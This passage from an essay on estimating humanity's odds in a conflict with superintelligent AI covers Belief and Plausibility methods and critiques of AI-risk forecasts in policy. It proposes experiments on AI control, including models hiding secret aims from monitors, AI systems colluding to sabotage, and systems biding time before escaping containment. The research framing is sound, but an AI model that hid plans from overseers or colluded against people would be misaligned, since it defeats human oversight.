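To apply this to a conflict, a person divides 100% into three parts: evidence that humans would survive, evidence that they would not, and ignorance. Someone who assigns 10%, 50% and 40% has a Belief in survival of 10% and a Plausibility of 50%. Someone who assigns 1%, 5% and 94% has a range from 1% to 95%. Lohn converts the three parts into a probability by ignoring the ignorance and comparing the other two. Both people then give humans about a 17% chance, although the first claims to know much more about the matter than the second.

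Disagreements can therefore be smaller than they look. Lohn shows that one group could put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, even if they agreed on how weak the evidence for a catastrophe is and disagreed only about how much evidence there is against one. In the 2023 study of worried experts and skeptics, the worried group gave weight to past cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones. The skeptics gave weight to how slowly most great changes happen, and put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

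The method has a serious weakness in combining opinions. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, a standard rule gives a combined Belief of 32%. If they represent certainty of safety, the same rule gives 4%. Most surveys don't ask which the experts mean, so nobody can confidently apply the method to old answers. Lohn also admits that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that people asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying to "quantify the unknowable".

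A simpler way to get a range is to vary the weights in the earlier mixture. With 0.8 on skill, 0.15 on preparation and 0.05 on position, the odds of survival are 11%. With 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, they are 34%. If both sets of weights seem reasonable, reporting a range of 11% to 34% is more honest than reporting 21.6%.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the possible values of a risk differ by factors of ten or more, because a few high values can dominate. The mixture has the reverse problem, since its most heavily weighted account gives humans a 1% chance and two less likely accounts raise the average to 21.6%. The average is still the right number for someone deciding whether to accept the risk of a conflict, because they don't know which account is true. It is less useful to someone who wants to improve the odds, because better monitoring might help a lot if preparation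 decides the conflict and almost not at all if skill does.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better explanation than an estimate of the odds of human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by having a good record with other forecasts. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, and they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

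A forecaster's good record doesn't help either, because it can hide large errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and around a trillion under another.

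The objection that small probabilities are hard to test is strong against an estimate that extinction has a 1% chance of happening by some date. It is weaker against the odds of surviving a conflict, because those may not be small. If a forecaster says 60% when the true chance is 20%, a few dozen comparable events are enough to reveal the error. But there are no comparable events here, so the objection about similar past cases still applies in full.

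The usual reply is that governments can't avoid the question, because what they do already implies an answer. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.1% of a country's annual income and would, if needed, prevent a loss that the country values at 100 years of income. It is worth buying if the chance that it makes the difference is more than

0.001 / 100 = 1 in 100,000.

A government that rejects a precaution because of its cost is acting as if the chance of disaster were too low to justify the expense, even if it refuses to give a number. Giving a number at least lets other people dispute it.

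But the same calculation can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. Governments also weigh things other than losses, including whether they have the right to impose a policy. So the reply shows that decisions about AI involve odds, but not that a survey's median is a good source for them.

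Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that can't be repeated, such as a landing on Mars by 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, but they object to basing policy on these particular estimates of AI risk. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

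Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, because people who judge a policy only by whether it would be worthwhile at negligible risk will favor doing little, and people who assume near-certain defeat will favor doing almost anything.

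Another reader pointed out that an estimate of survival can depend on precautions that people might drop because of the estimate. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, and people were sure to succeed in pushing it aside. The chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the mission for that reason. Similarly, someone might give humans good odds against a superintelligence because they expect companies to guard their data centers carefully. A government that reads only the final number might decide that guarding them is unnecessary, and the number would then be wrong. Anyone who estimates the odds of survival should therefore state which precautions they assume.

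### Testing smaller claims

No experiment can test whether humanity would survive a conflict, but the accounts in the mixture also make smaller predictions, some of which researchers could test.

| Claim | Possible experiment | Result that favors humans |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger attacker beats defenders who have a weaker AI they trust | Attack a simulated network with a security team on duty | The defenders usually keep control |
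| A capable system can hide a plan from the people watching it | One team gives a model a secret aim, and another tries to find it | The second team usually succeeds |
| AI systems from rival companies would join forces against people | Put them in one simulated workplace and have some propose sabotage | The others usually refuse or report it |
| Skill overcomes almost any disadvantage | Handicap matches in strategy games where players can hide their moves | The advantage humans need stops growing as the AI improves |

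A result should shift weight toward the accounts under which it was more probable. Each account's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability of the result under that account, then divided by the sum of these products across all accounts so that the new weights add up to one.

Take the first experiment, and suppose the defenders usually keep control. Someone might have given this a 20% chance if skill decides conflicts, 60% if preparation does and 80% if position does. With the weights from the earlier mixture, the products are

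0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08,

which add up to 0.38. Dividing by 0.38 gives new weights of about 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21, and the odds of survival rise from 21.6% to 38%. If the defenders usually lost instead, the same method would lower the odds to 11%.

Before the experiment, this person thinks there is a 38% chance of the good result and a 62% chance of the bad one. Averaging the two possible answers, weighted by those probabilities, gives 21.6% again. If you expect an experiment to make you more worried on average, you should already be more worried.

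Some results should change our estimates little or not at all. In the code for its 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of AI doom at 3%. She would still say 3% after a serious cyberattack, so learning whether one happens has no value for her estimate. Similarly, an AI that breaks into an undefended network shouldn't change the weights much, because all three accounts predict that a highly capable AI could do that. The versions with active defenders are more informative because the accounts predict different outcomes for them.

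People should write down these probabilities before they see the result. Otherwise a pessimist can say the defenders won only because the attacker was too weak, and an optimist can say they lost only because they were badly trained. Both excuses might be true, but neither person would ever have to change their mind.

Today's systems are also far below superintelligence, so the results should count for less. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the network experiment is relevant to a real conflict, and that if it isn't, the defenders have an even chance of winning whichever account is true. Their chances of winning under each account then move halfway towards 50%, to 35%, 55% and 65%, and a win raises the odds of survival only to 29%.

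Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a theory of large disasters correctly predicts smaller ones. Someone who thinks humans could never contain a superintelligence should be able to predict how often they will fail to contain much weaker systems, and anyone can compare that forecast with the incidents that companies report. But few reported incidents would be ambiguous evidence, because we would see few if containment worked well or if the most capable systems were waiting for a better moment to act.

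The most useful experiments would repeat the same contest with a wider gap in capability each time. If defenders with a trusted AI held out against an attacker one generation ahead, researchers could try two generations, then three. A steady fall in the defenders' success rate would support the view that skill decides conflicts, while little change would count against it. Researchers would still have to guess how defenders would fare against attackers stronger than any they can build.
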